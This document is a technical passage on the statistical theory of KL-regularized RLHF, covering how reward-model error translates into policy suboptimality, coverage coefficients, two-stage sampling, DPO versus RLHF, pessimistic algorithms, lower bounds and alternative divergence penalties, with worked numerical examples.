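If the reward is linear, the reward error is Δ(x,a) = ⟨v, φ(x,a)⟩ with v = θ̂ − θ*. Its variance then depends on how the features vary among responses to the same prompt. Let

Σ_t = E_x Cov_{p_t}(φ(x,a))

be the covariance matrix of the features under p_t, computed separately for each prompt and then averaged. The gap becomes

J(π*) − J(π̂) = (1/β) ∫₀¹ t · ‖v‖²_{Σ_t} dt, where ‖v‖²_{Σ_t} = vᵀ Σ_t v.

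An error in one weight affects the suboptimality only if the corresponding feature varies among the responses these policies give to a prompt. For example, if π* and π̂ both write answers of a fixed length to each prompt, the policies between them do so too, and an error in the length weight has no effect on the suboptimality.

For linear rewards, Σ_t/β² is the Fisher information of the Gibbs policy, which measures how much the policy changes when the weights change. Liu obtained a Fisher-weighted constant with the same factor 1/(2β) for sequential problems. In Liu's setting, the rewards are known and the learner estimates how its actions change the situation, so the relevant error is in each action's estimated long-run value. In simulations of seven such problems, with a million samples per state and action, the predicted loss was within 2.1% of the measured loss.

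The formula for the gap resembles the error bound for fitted rewards. The variance of Δ is half the mean squared difference between its values at two independent responses to the same prompt. So ‖v‖²_{Σ_t} is half the mean squared error of the estimated reward differences on pairs sampled from p_t. By the earlier bound, the same kind of error on the pairs that people compared, ‖v‖²_Σ, is at most R_n², which shrinks as 1/n. If the compared pairs represent pairs from p_t well enough, the gap shrinks as 1/n too.

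### The published versions

Zhao and colleagues introduced this kind of analysis to KL-regularized RLHF in 2024. Their Lemma 3.9 uses a single policy p_s between π* and π̂, for some s between 0 and 1, in place of the integral. In the notation used here, it states the equality

J(π*) − J(π̂) = (1/β) · E_x Var_{p_s}(Δ).

Wang and colleagues gave a fuller derivation in 2026, as the proof of their Lemma 4, and reached

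J(π*) − J(π̂) = (s/β) · E_x Var_{p_s}(Δ).

The second version is correct. By the mean value theorem, the total loss between t = 0 and t = 1 equals the rate of loss at some intermediate point s, and that rate contains the factor s. (Both papers call this point γ, but here γ denotes the smallest slope of σ.) The proof in Zhao and colleagues' appendix includes the factor, but their statement of the lemma omits it. The omission matters if the statement is read as an equality, because s is close to 1/2 for small errors, so the stated value is about twice the true gap.

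It does not affect the inequality that both papers go on to use,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (1/β) · E_{p_s} Δ²,

since s is at most 1 and a variance is never larger than the corresponding mean square. The integral gives a slightly sharper bound, 1/(2β) times the largest value of E_x Var_{p_t}(Δ) along the path.

Replacing the variance with the mean square needs care when the data are comparisons, because a shift in Δ that depends only on the prompt can make the mean of Δ² large without changing the variance or the gap. One therefore has to subtract a suitable function of the prompt from Δ before squaring it. Zhao and colleagues allow for this in their definition of coverage for preference data.

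### Two equally good responses

Suppose there is one prompt with two responses, the reference model gives each a probability of 1/2, and their true rewards are equal. Then π* also gives each a probability of 1/2. If r̂ overrates the first response by δ relative to the second, π̂ gives it the probability q = σ(δ/β), and the gap is

β · [ q log(2q) + (1 − q) log(2(1 − q)) ].

Under π* the variance of the error is δ²/4, so the small-error approximation predicts a gap of δ²/(8β).

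| β | Error δ in the reward difference | Probability of the overrated response | Gap | δ²/(8β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.011 | 0.0125 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.033 | 0.050 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.060 | 0.200 |

At β = 1, halving the error from 0.2 to 0.1 divides the gap by four, as the squared law predicts. The factor s is necessary because, at an error of 0.2, the variance stays between 0.0099 and 0.0100 for every p_s between π* and π̂, so it cannot equal the gap of 0.0050.

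At β = 0.1, the same halving of the error divides the gap by only three. An error of 0.2 is twice β and raises the probability of one response from 0.50 to 0.88. As that response comes to dominate, the variance falls from 0.010 to 0.0042, so the gap grows more slowly than the square of the error. The squared law therefore holds only locally, for small errors, and weakens once the error exceeds β.

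In this example the gap can never exceed β log 2, or 0.069 at β = 0.1, because the two responses are equally good and a policy that always gives the same one loses only the KL penalty. When the true rewards differ, a large error also costs reward. Liu compared two possible cases, one in which the first response is better by D and one in which the second is. With a uniform reference model, the gaps of any single policy in the two cases add up to at least

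2β log cosh(D/(2β)).

This is about D²/(4β) when D is small compared with β, and about D − 1.4β when D is large. The change from quadratic to linear loss therefore comes from the regularized objective, and no other way of choosing the policy would avoid it.

### Without the penalty

Without a KL penalty, the best policy chooses a response with the highest estimated reward. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves that when several actions tie for the highest value, an arbitrarily small change in reward can switch a deterministic optimal policy from one of them to another. Even if the policy chooses uniformly at random among m tied actions, a tiny bonus for one of them makes it the only optimal choice, and its probability jumps from 1/m to 1.

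Switching between two responses loses reward unless they are exactly tied. Suppose the first response is better by 0.01, and an error of 0.02 makes the second look better by 0.01. The unregularized policy then always gives the second response and loses 0.01. If the true difference and the error are both ten times smaller, the loss is also ten times smaller, so the loss is proportional to the error. With a uniform reference model and β = 1, the regularized gap is about 0.00005 in the first case and a hundred times smaller in the second, because it scales with the square of the error.

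Xu also proved that entropy regularization, which is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference model, prevents the jumps. The policy then changes by at most a constant times the change in reward, but it is more random.

### The policies behind the variance

The gap depends on the variance of the reward error under the policies p_t between π* and π̂, but the data came from other policies, often the reference model. Labellers cannot compare responses from the intermediate policies, because every p_t with t below 1 depends on the unknown true reward.

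The difference can be large when β is small. Suppose all responses to a prompt are equally good, but r̂ overrates one of them by 1, and the reference model gives that response with probability 0.001. The variance of the error under the reference model is then only about 0.001. The table shows the result of using this variance to predict the gap.

| β | Probability of the overrated response under π̂ | Gap | Prediction from the reference model's variance |
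|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0027 | 0.0010 | 0.0005 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.005 |

Both rows use the same estimate, with the same average accuracy on the reference model's responses. But at β = 0.1, π̂ gives the overrated response almost every time, and the gap is more than a hundred times the small-error approximation. The approximation is too low here because the variance rises as the policy moves. In the earlier example of two equally good responses, the variance fell, so the approximation was too high.

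Turning the formula into a guarantee requires relating these policies to the ones that produced the data. Wang and colleagues do this by bounding how much any two Gibbs policies can differ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the probabilities that two such policies give to the same response differ by at most a factor of e^(2/β), which is about 7 at β = 1 but about 485 million at β = 0.1.

Zhao and colleagues avoid the exponential factor by assuming that the reference model covers the responses well. They first collect enough data from the reference model to bring the reward error below β at every response it can produce. They then train an intermediate policy on these data and use it to collect more. Any response is then at most e⁴ (about 55) times as likely under p_s as under the intermediate policy, whatever the value of β.

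Liu gives a bound that involves only the learned policy π̂. If the error's range is at most β for every prompt, the gap is at most 0.72/β times the average variance of the error under π̂. Unlike the policies in between, π̂ can be sampled from. But the range condition applies to every response, including those that appear rarely or never in the data.

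## How many samples does the squared error save, and what must the reference model cover?

The number of comparisons required grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε² with the two-stage sampling of Zhao and colleagues, provided the reference model covers the responses well.

### Coverage measured by reward error

Fitting a reward controls its average squared error on responses from π0. Zhao and colleagues define a coverage coefficient, D², that converts this average into a limit at any single response. For numerical ratings, D² is the smallest number such that, for any two rewards r and r′ in the class and every response that π0 can produce,

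(r′(x,a) − r(x,a))² ≤ D² · E_π0 (r′ − r)².

If D² = 100, a root-mean-square error of 0.01 on the reference model's responses guarantees an error of at most 0.1 everywhere.

The version for preferences subtracts a prompt-dependent shift b(x) and uses the variance among responses to the same prompt:

(r′(x,a) − r(x,a) − b(x))² ≤ D² · E_x Var_π0(r′ − r).

For linear rewards, let φ̄(x) be the average features of the reference model's responses to x, and let Σ_ref = E_x Cov_π0(φ). Choosing b(x) = ⟨θ′ − θ, φ̄(x)⟩ and applying Cauchy–Schwarz gives

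D² ≤ max over x and a of (φ(x,a) − φ̄(x))ᵀ Σ_ref⁻¹ (φ(x,a) − φ̄(x)).

The right side is the largest squared length of a centred feature vector, measured with the inverse covariance. Suppose a response has two 0-or-1 features, one for being accurate and one for being long. For every prompt, half the reference model's responses are accurate and, independently, 1% are long, so the features have variances 0.25 and 0.0099. A long, accurate response differs from the average by (0.5, 0.99), so its squared length is 1 + 99 = 100. If half the responses were long, the squared length would be 2 for every response.

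That 2 is the best possible value for two features. The squared length averages exactly d over the reference model's responses, so its maximum cannot be lower than d. Zhao and colleagues say that some π0 achieves order d through G-optimal design, a classical method of choosing samples to minimize the largest prediction variance. This claim needs a qualification for preferences. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) proved that centred features allow the value d for one prompt at a time, but for all prompts together they proved only d² and left open whether order d is possible. Their design also chooses how often to use each prompt, whereas here the prompts come from a fixed distribution.

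### Coverage measured by probability ratios

Older definitions of coverage compare probabilities instead of rewards. Global policy coverage, C_GL, is the largest value of π(a|x)/π0(a|x) over all policies, prompts and responses. A policy can give one response with probability 1, so C_GL equals one divided by the smallest probability that π0 gives to any response. C_GL is enormous for language models. If π0 gives each of 100 successive tokens a probability of one half, the complete response has a probability of about 10^−30, so C_GL is at least 10^30.

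*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy et al., 2024) considers only policies whose average KL divergence from π0 is at most some radius ρ. The largest probability ratio among these policies is the KL-ball coverage, C_ρ. The restriction is natural because the Gibbs policy satisfies it with ρ = 2R/β when estimated rewards lie between −R and R. The Gibbs policy does at least as well as π0 on the estimated objective, so its KL penalty cannot exceed the estimated reward it gains over π0, which is at most 2R.

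A bounded divergence still permits very large ratios. Song and colleagues point out that if a policy assigns probability p to a response, the ratio for that response can be as large as e^(ρ/p). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, ρ is 20. If a response then has reference probability 10^−30, some policy in the ball gives it a probability of about 0.3, so C_ρ is at least 3 × 10^29, hardly better than C_GL. Most policies in the ball are irrelevant to RLHF. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, a Gibbs policy makes any response at most e^(1/β) times as likely as π0 does, which is about 22,000 times at β = 0.1.

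C_ρ is never larger than C_GL, but neither has a fixed order relative to D².

| Example | Bound on D² | C_GL |
|---|---|---|
| The accuracy and length example, with one response for each of the four combinations | 100 | 200 |
| The same, with a million equally likely paraphrases of each response | 100 | 200 million |
| M equally frequent prompts with unrelated rewards, each with two equally likely responses | M | 2 |

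Paraphrases leave D² unchanged because they share features, which means data about one paraphrase also help estimate the rewards of the others. In the last example, two reward functions may differ on a single prompt. Averaging over M prompts then divides the difference by M, even though π0 gives each response half the time.

### Why DPO needs broader coverage

Song and colleagues used these definitions to separate DPO from RLHF with an explicit reward model. They call the second method online because it samples responses from the current policy during training, even though it uses no new human labels.

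Their counterexample has one prompt and three responses, and π0 never produces the third. With β = 1, consider a policy that multiplies π*'s probabilities for the first two responses by 0.905 and gives the remaining 0.095 to the third. DPO's implied reward, β log(π/π0), drops by 0.1 for each of the first two responses. The difference between those two rewards is unchanged, so the policy fits the comparisons exactly as well as π* does. But its KL divergence from π0 is infinite, so its regularized objective is −∞. Training on a bounded reward model, with a KL penalty computed on the policy's own responses, rules this policy out. Song and colleagues constructed a similar failure for identity preference optimization, a close relative of DPO.

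A real language model gives every token a positive probability, so the loss would be finite. If the third response had reference probability 10^−30, no realistic dataset would contain it. If rewards also differed by at most 1, the policy above would still lose about 6, far more than the range of rewards.

Song and colleagues also proved upper bounds on the regularized gap. Let ε_r be the mean squared reward error on the reference model's responses. The gap is at most of order C_GL · √ε_r for DPO and C_ρ · √ε_r for RLHF. The counterexample is the stronger part of the argument, because two upper bounds are weak evidence about which method is better, and C_ρ can be almost as large as C_GL. Both bounds also have the slow rate: if ε_r shrinks as 1/n, the RLHF bound requires on the order of C_ρ²/ε² comparisons to guarantee a gap of ε.

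### Sampling in two stages

The algorithm of Zhao and colleagues, two-stage mixed-policy sampling, collects labels in only two batches:

1. Sample m prompts and two responses to each from π0, and ask labellers to compare them.
2. Fit a first reward r̂0 by maximum likelihood and compute its Gibbs policy, the intermediate policy.
3. Sample n new prompts and two responses to each from the intermediate policy, and collect labels again.
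4. Refit the reward on all m + n comparisons, and output the Gibbs policy for the new estimate r̂.

The first batch only needs to be large enough to bring the reward error below β at every response. Let N be the covering number of the reward class, the number of rewards needed to approximate every member to within a small tolerance at all prompts and responses. After m comparisons, the mean squared error on responses from π0 is of order log N/m. By the definition of D², the squared error at any one response is then at most of order D² · log N/m. Setting this equal to β² gives m of order D² · log N/β², in which the target gap ε does not appear.

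Once the reward errors are below β, the intermediate policy's probabilities are within a constant factor of those of every policy p_s in the previous section's variance formula. The reward of p_s lies between r* and r̂, so it is within β of r*. The first estimate r̂0, which defines the intermediate policy, is also within β of r*. The two rewards therefore differ by at most 2β, and the terms e^(r/β) in the two Gibbs formulas differ by a factor of at most e². The normalizing sums can contribute another factor of e², which gives the constant e⁴ in the previous section.

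The second batch gives a mean squared error of order (log N)/n on the intermediate policy's responses. Under p_s, this error is at most e⁴ times larger, and the suboptimality gap is at most 1/β times the error under p_s. An n of order (log N)/(βε) is therefore enough for a gap of at most ε. The final fit uses both batches because r̂ must also stay within β of r* at responses that the intermediate policy rarely gives.

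For ratings between 0 and B, Theorem 3.8 of Zhao and colleagues guarantees a gap of order ε, with probability at least 1 − 5δ, when

m is of order B² · D² · log(N/δ)/β² and n is of order B² · log(N/δ)/(βε).

Theorem 4.7 gives the same result for comparisons, with e^B in place of B² and probability at least 1 − 6δ. The exponential again comes from the flat parts of the Bradley–Terry curve. The hidden constants are large. In the proof for ratings, they are 128 for the first batch and about 43e⁴, or 2,300, for the second. The formulas therefore show how the sample size scales, but they can't be used to set a labelling budget.

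For linear rewards, the covering number is of order (1 + R/ε_c)^d for weights of length at most R and tolerance ε_c, as Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits under Single-Policy Concentrability*, note. Its logarithm is d times a logarithmic factor. Leaving out logarithms and the reward range, the two batches become

m of order d · D²/β² and n of order d/(βε).

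Since the linear bound on D² is at least d, the first batch is at least of order d²/β². With 4,096 features and β = 0.1, d²/β² is about 1.7 billion, while d/(βε) at ε = 0.001 is about 41 million. In high dimensions, most of the samples that the guarantee requires can be needed just to reach the region where the squared law applies.

### Adding coverage instead of multiplying by it

The two-stage bound has the form D²/β² + 1/(βε), times common factors. Its dependence on coverage is additive because D² appears only in the first term, which doesn't depend on ε. If the learner takes all its data from π0, the same analysis gives D²/(βε), so D² multiplies the number of samples needed for each further improvement in accuracy. The table uses β = 0.1 and D² = 100, as in the example with few long responses, and omits the common factors.

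| Target gap ε | First batch, D²/β² | Second batch, 1/(βε) | Total | All data from π0, D²/(βε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 110,000 | 10,000,000 |

The batches are the same size when ε = β/D². When ε is smaller, the total number of samples depends mostly on the target accuracy, and coverage hardly matters. When ε is larger, the first batch makes up most of the total, so relaxing the target saves few samples.

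When the data are fixed, a better analysis could not, in general, remove the coverage factor from the sample count. In the setting of Ji and colleagues described earlier, where C* bounds the ratio of π* to π0, the worst case requires S·A·C*/(βε) samples at the fast rate and S·A·C*/ε² at the slow rate, up to logarithmic factors.

Kim and colleagues found the same contrast for linear rewards and comparisons, using a coverage factor C based on feature covariances. They measure the error e in the policy's weights, which are the reward weights divided by β. A learner that samples only from π0 needs at least C/e² comparisons in the worst case. When rewards are bounded, a learner that runs DPO repeatedly on its own responses needs about 1/(β²e²) or C · log(1/(βe)), whichever is larger. The KL divergence from π* is at most of order e², so a gap of ε corresponds to e² of about ε/β. The term 1/(β²e²)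 then becomes 1/(βε), the size of Zhao and colleagues' second batch. Kim and colleagues' bound therefore has a similar additive form, but its proof is different and it requires several rounds of sampling instead of two.

With KL-ball coverage in place of D², the additive form disappears. Corollary 4.10 of Zhao and colleagues sets both batches to order

C_ρ · e^B · log(N/δ)/(βε), with ρ = 2B/β.

The proof compares p_s directly with π0, so the intermediate policy brings no advantage. The resulting sample count is still lower than the C_ρ²/ε² implied by Song and colleagues' bound whenever ε is well below β · C_ρ. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether an additive bound is possible under this condition.

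We don't know how well real reference models satisfy any of these conditions. Zhao and colleagues mention that picking the best of several responses from π0 competes with well-tuned PPO on open-ended conversation, and that reference models can solve most mathematics problems if they may answer many times. Both observations suggest that π0 produces good responses reasonably often. But D² also depends on bad and unusual responses, because an overrated bad response can mislead the policy as easily as an underrated good one.

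### The lower bound and the crossover at ε = β

Zhao and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case when ε is small. For β below 1/4 and ε below 1/256, there is a problem on which every algorithm needs at least a constant times

log N · min(1/(βε), 1/ε²)

samples. The bound holds for ratings and for comparisons, including when the learner chooses its responses as it goes along.

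The hard problem has M equally frequent prompts with two responses each. One response is better by c, and the learner must find out which one separately for every prompt. With n samples, each prompt receives about n/M labels, and distinguishing the responses takes about 1/c² of them. With a uniform reference model, a policy that leans towards the wrong response loses at least

β · log cosh(c/(2β)).

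This is half the two-case total in the previous section, so it also changes from quadratic to linear as c grows past β. A loss of ε requires c proportional to √(βε) in the quadratic range and to ε in the linear range, so the required numbers of samples are of order M/(βε) and M/ε², respectively. The proof uses c = 8√(βε) when ε is below β/64 and c = 64ε otherwise. The conditions on β and ε keep c below 1/4 in both cases.

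Either response to each prompt can be the better one, so the class contains 2^M rewards and log N is proportional to M. The coverage coefficient is also of order M, since the construction gives log N, although the theorem states order N. On this problem the two-stage upper bound is M²/β² + M/(βε), which matches the lower bound only when ε is at most about β/M, although Zhao and colleagues describe the upper and lower bounds as matching in the paper's published version. Ji and colleagues observe that the lower bound does not capture the effect of coverage, so it cannot be used to determine whether the first batch has to be as large as D²/β².

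1/(βε) and 1/ε² are equal when ε = β. For smaller ε, the squared law reduces the number of samples by a factor of β/ε. In the earlier example with β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the reduction is a hundredfold, from 1,000,000 to 10,000 before common factors. Kim and colleagues report that standard implementations set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At β = 0.01, the reduction for ε = 0.001 is only tenfold, and D²/β² is a hundred times larger than at β = 0.1.

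Liu found the same crossover in problems with many successive decisions, where the required number of samples is proportional to 1/(ε · max(ε, β)) up to logarithms. In simulations with an effective horizon H of 40 decisions and four values of β, the loss fell as 1/√n until n, the number of samples per state and action, reached about H³/β², and as 1/n after that. From 100 to 30 million samples, the loss stayed within a factor of 3.6 of the predicted formula.

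Zhao and colleagues ran a smaller simulation of their own algorithm. Prompts were random unit vectors in ten dimensions, and each of the five responses had a hidden vector of length 5, drawn at random. A response's reward was the inner product of its hidden vector with the prompt. The reference model chose uniformly among the responses. Over ten repetitions, two equal batches gave a much smaller gap than the same total number of samples from π0, and the number of samples needed depended strongly on β. They report the results only as plots. A uniform choice among five responses gives the best coverage this problem allows, with D² for ratings equal to 50, the number of weights. The experiment therefore supports sampling from an intermediate policy but does not test the predicted dependence on D².

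## Can a fixed dataset reach the fast rate if it covers only the best policy?

Until 2025, guarantees for a fixed dataset offered either the fast rate or the weak coverage condition. Offline GSHF, the pessimistic algorithm of Xiong and colleagues, needs coverage of π* alone, but its bound has the slow rate. The first stage of two-stage sampling reaches the fast rate on its own, but only if the reference model covers every response. Zhao and colleagues (2025) obtained both properties at once with a pessimistic algorithm called KL-PCB. (Their first author, Qingyue Zhao, is not the Zhao who led the two-stage paper.)

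### Coverage of the best policy

The coverage coefficient D² has a version for each response. Let D²(x,a) be the largest value of

(r′(x,a) − r(x,a))² / E_π0 (r′ − r)²

over all pairs of rewards r and r′ in the class. The D² of the previous section is the maximum of D²(x,a) over all prompts and responses. Single-policy concentrability requires only that its average under the optimal policy,

D²(π*) = E_π* D²(x,a),

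is finite, and the sample size then depends on this average. For comparisons, one subtracts a prompt-dependent shift and uses the variance among responses to the same prompt, as before. For linear rewards, D²(π*) is then at most the average under π*, instead of the maximum, of the squared length of the centred feature vector.

In the earlier example, half the reference model's responses were accurate and 1% were long, and the long ones made D² equal to 100. Suppose that accuracy adds 2 to the true reward, length adds nothing, and β = 1. The optimal policy π* then raises the share of accurate responses from 50% to 88% and leaves the share of long ones at 1%. Accuracy contributes 1 to the squared norm for every response. Length contributes 99 for a long response and 0.01 for a short one, which averages to 1 over π*'s responses. So D²(π*) is 2, compared with 100 for D². If labellers liked long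 responses enough that half of π*'s responses were long, D²(π*) would be about 50.

### The algorithm

KL-PCB has three steps:

1. Fit a reward r̄ to the data, by least squares for ratings or by maximum likelihood for comparisons.
2. Subtract the term Γ(x,a) = W · D(x,a) to obtain r̂. For ratings between 0 and 1, W² is 128 · log(2N/δ)/(3n) plus a small term for the tolerance of the covering, where N is again the covering number of the reward class.
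3. Output the Gibbs policy for r̂.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted reward r̄ is within Γ of the true reward at every response. The lowered estimate r̂ therefore lies between r* − 2Γ and r*.

For linear rewards, Γ is almost the same as the per-response penalty in Offline GSHF, so the faster rate comes almost entirely from a better proof. Each is a constant of order √(d/n) times the length of a feature vector, measured with an inverse covariance matrix. Xiong and colleagues use the covariance of the dataset, whereas Zhao and colleagues use the exact covariance under the reference model, which in practice engineers would have to estimate from unlabelled responses.

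### Why errors of one sign need less coverage

The squared-error bound on the regularized gap is (1/β) · E_{p_s} Δ², where p_s is an unknown policy between π* and π̂. Data that cover only π* might provide little information about responses from p_s. Zhao and colleagues showed that if Δ is never positive, π* can replace p_s in this bound.

To see why, follow the mean squared error along the path from π* to π̂. For one prompt, the formula for the change in p_t gives

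d/dt E_{p_t} Δ² = (1/β) · (E_{p_t} Δ³ − E_{p_t} Δ² · E_{p_t} Δ).

The bracket is the covariance of Δ² and Δ. When Δ is never positive, a larger Δ means a smaller Δ², so the covariance cannot be positive. Zhao and colleagues prove this with two applications of Jensen's inequality. The mean squared error is therefore largest at the start of the path, where the policy is π*, and

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (1/β) · E_π* Δ².

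Using the integral formula for the gap instead of a single intermediate policy improves the constant to 1/(2β).

An underestimate makes the policy avoid the responses where the error is large, while an overestimate draws the policy towards them. In an earlier example, all responses were equally good, the reference model gave one of them with probability 0.001, and β was 0.1. Overrating that response by 1 produced a gap of 0.64. If r̂ underrates it by 1, the gap is only 0.0001, because the policy only gives up a response that the reference model rarely gave.

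In the slow bound, pessimism only removes the error under the learned policy, whereas here the sign of the error also determines the policy under which the squared error is averaged.

### The sample size

Since Δ² is at most 4Γ², the gap is at most 4W² · D²(π*)/β. For a small enough target ε, the number of ratings that guarantees a gap of ε is therefore of order

D²(π*) · log(N/δ)/(βε).

Zhao and colleagues obtained the same fast rate for pairwise comparison data. The argument changes little, because Δ only needs to be nonpositive after we subtract a suitable function of the prompt. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve affects only the constant in the bound.

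For linear rewards, log N is about d, so the sample size is of order d · D²(π*)/(βε), up to logarithms. This can be large even when coverage is good. If the features vary under π* much as they do under the reference model, D²(π*) is about d, and the sample size is of order d²/(βε).

The whole-policy penalty of Offline GSHF has a slow rate, but its coverage factor is smaller because it depends only on the shift in average features between π0 and π*. If κ is the squared length of that shift, measured with the inverse covariance, the sample size is of order d · κ/ε². Leaving out constants, the bound for KL-PCB is smaller only when the target gap ε is below β · κ/D²(π*), which is about 0.00002 when β = 0.1, κ = 1 and D²(π*) = 4,096. For a language model with thousands of features, the older Offline GSHF bound may well be smaller at any accuracy that matters in practice.

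### Why coverage multiplies the sample size

With two-stage sampling, coverage affected only the size of the first batch. In the bound for KL-PCB it multiplies the whole sample size, and Zhao and colleagues showed in the version they revised for ICLR 2026 that this is unavoidable. The first version had borrowed the lower bound of the two-stage paper, which contains no coverage factor. The revised one states that, in the worst case, a learner with a fixed dataset needs at least a constant times

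C* · log N · min(1/(βε), 1/ε²)

samples, where C* again bounds the ratio of π* to π0.

A small example shows where the factor comes from. Let β = 0.1, and suppose a prompt has two possible responses and the reference model gives the second only 1% of the time. If the second response's reward is higher by 0.46, π* gives each response half the time, so the ratio for the second is 50. Suppose also that the learner knows the first reward and estimates the second from ratings with noise variance 1. If the dataset has n ratings of the reference model's responses, about n/100 of them are for the second response, so the squared error of its estimated reward is about 100/n. The small-error formula then gives a gap of about 125/n. If the rated responses came from π* instead, half the ratings would be for the second response and the gap would be about 2.5/n, which is 50 times smaller.

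A learner that can request labels can approximate the second situation by sampling from an intermediate policy. In a fixed dataset, the rare response stays rare no matter how large n is, and no estimation method can recover the missing ratings.

The upper bound of Zhao and colleagues measures coverage by D²(π*), while their lower bound uses C*. These measures differ most when every response has its own unrelated reward. With S prompts and A responses to each, D²(π*) equals the sum of π*(a|x)/π0(a|x) over all prompts and responses, which can be as large as S·A·C*. Log N is then about S·A, so the guarantee for KL-PCB requires S²A²C*/(βε) samples. The lower bound, which is proved using problems with only two responses per prompt, is S·C*/(βε).

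### How the rate depends on β and the sample size

Ji and colleagues closed this gap in 2026 for problems with unrelated rewards and noisy ratings, with the matching sample size S·A·C*/(βε) cited earlier. They improved the upper bound by changing the penalty in KL-PCB. If the dataset contains k ratings of a response, they subtract

√(4 · log(2SA/δ)/k)

from its average rating. The general penalty has to hold for every reward function in the class at once, which brings in log N, or about S·A. The new one depends only on the ratings of the response itself, and this saves a factor of S·A.

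Their analysis also covers weak regularization. When β is small, dividing the squared error by β gives a bound larger than the error itself, so the proof uses the slow argument instead. The smaller of the two bounds is the best possible guarantee up to logarithms. The worst-case gap is of order √(S·A·C*/n) until n is large enough for β to exceed that value, and of order S·A·C*/(βn) from then on.

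The table evaluates these expressions for ten prompts, ten responses to each and C* = 10, without constants and logarithms.

| Ratings n | Gap at β = 0.1 | Gap at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

The fast rate begins at 100,000 ratings when β = 0.1 and at 10 million when β = 0.01. The gap at the switch is about β in both columns, so Ji and colleagues find the same crossover at ε = β as in the previous section. With fewer than about S·A·C* ratings (up to a logarithmic factor), no algorithm guarantees a gap much smaller than a constant.

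The slow regime has a factor A that is absent from the best rate without a KL penalty, √(S·C*/n), where C* refers to a policy that picks one best response. Suppose there is one prompt with 30 responses, of which 10 are equally good and 20 are worse, and the reference model chooses uniformly. Without a penalty, the comparison policy can always give the same good response, so C* is 30. With even a tiny KL penalty, π* divides its probability equally among all ten good responses, so C* is 3. Finding a good response is equally hard in both cases, so a bound that uses the smaller coefficient needs the factor A. Ji and colleagues built their hardest examples for weak regularization this way, with about two thirds of the responses suboptimal. For strong regularization, they used examples in which many rewards are uncertain, because the penalized objective requires the right probability for each response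 and the losses from separate errors add up.

They leave the extension to linear rewards open. No result yet establishes the best dependence on coverage and dimension for linear rewards over the full range of β.

### Penalties for which the reference model is enough

The need to cover π* is a property of the KL penalty, and some other penalties remove it. An f-divergence measures the distance between two policies through the ratio of their probabilities, u = π(a|x)/π0(a|x). It has the form

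D_f(π ‖ π0) = E_π0 f(u),

where f is convex and f(1) = 0. The choice f(u) = u log u gives the KL divergence used so far, and f(u) = (u − 1)²/2 gives the χ²-divergence. The function f is α-strongly convex if its second derivative f″ is at least α everywhere. The χ²-divergence has f″ = 1, so it satisfies this with α = 1. For the KL divergence, f″(u) = 1/u, which approaches zero as the ratio grows.

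For strongly convex f, Zhao and colleagues proved that a sample size of order

log N/(αβε)

is sufficient, and that in the worst case it is also necessary. It contains no coverage factor, and the algorithm subtracts no penalty for uncertainty. It fits the reward by least squares and outputs the policy that maximizes the estimated objective. They explain that such a penalty keeps the learned policy closer to π0 than the KL penalty does.

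The formula that splits the gap into two error terms and a difference in the estimated objective makes this precise. Let û and u* be the probability ratios of π̂ and π*, and define

h² = E_π0 (û − u*)² and e² = E_π0 Δ².

The two error terms add up to E_π0 [(û − u*) · Δ], which is at most e·h by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Strong convexity makes π* worse than π̂ on the estimated objective by at least αβh²/2. Therefore

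J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ e·h − αβh²/2 ≤ e²/(2αβ).

The last step maximizes the middle expression over h. Here e² is the mean squared error on the reference model's responses, which least squares controls. The bound holds for errors of any size and either sign.

The KL penalty is also strongly convex when distance between policies is measured by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. This gives a squared-error bound, but the bound depends on the largest error at any response instead of the average error under π0. Controlling the largest error again requires π0 to cover everything.

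### Forward KL

Forward KL reverses the arguments of the divergence and penalizes KL(π0 ‖ π), which corresponds to f(u) = −log u. Earlier analyses of this penalty either gave the slow rate or did not apply. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, by Zhao, Ji and colleagues, gave the first fast rate for this penalty with a fixed dataset. The second derivative f″(u) = 1/u² falls even faster than for ordinary KL, so the fast rate cannot come from strong convexity.

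A small-error calculation separates the source of the rate from the source of the coverage condition. If f is smooth and π* gives every response positive probability, then for one prompt

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≈ (1/(2β)) · Σ_a w(a) · (Δ(a) − c)², where w(a) = π0(a)/f″(π*(a)/π0(a))

and c is the average of Δ with weights w. The error enters squared whenever f has positive curvature at the ratios that π* uses. How quickly this curvature falls at large ratios determines the weights, and so decides which responses the data must cover.

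The next table applies the three penalties to the earlier example, where r̂ overrates a rare response (reference probability 0.001) by 1. Again β = 0.1, and each gap is measured under the objective that uses the corresponding penalty.

| Penalty | f″(u) | Weight w on squared error | Probability of the overrated response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π ‖ π0) | 1/u | π* | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| Forward KL | 1/u² | π*²/π0 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
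| χ² | 1 | π0 | 0.011 | 0.005 |

With forward KL, the weight contains an extra factor π*/π0, so poor coverage of π* does more harm when errors are small. The smaller gap in the table is consistent with this, because the approximation holds only for errors much smaller than the table's error of 1. Forward KL also gives little protection against extremely rare responses whose reward is overestimated. At β = 0.1, an overestimate of 1 raises such a response's probability to about 0.9, even if the reference model produces it only once in 10^30 responses. Under the ordinary KL penalty, the same overestimate multiplies its probability by at most about 22,000.

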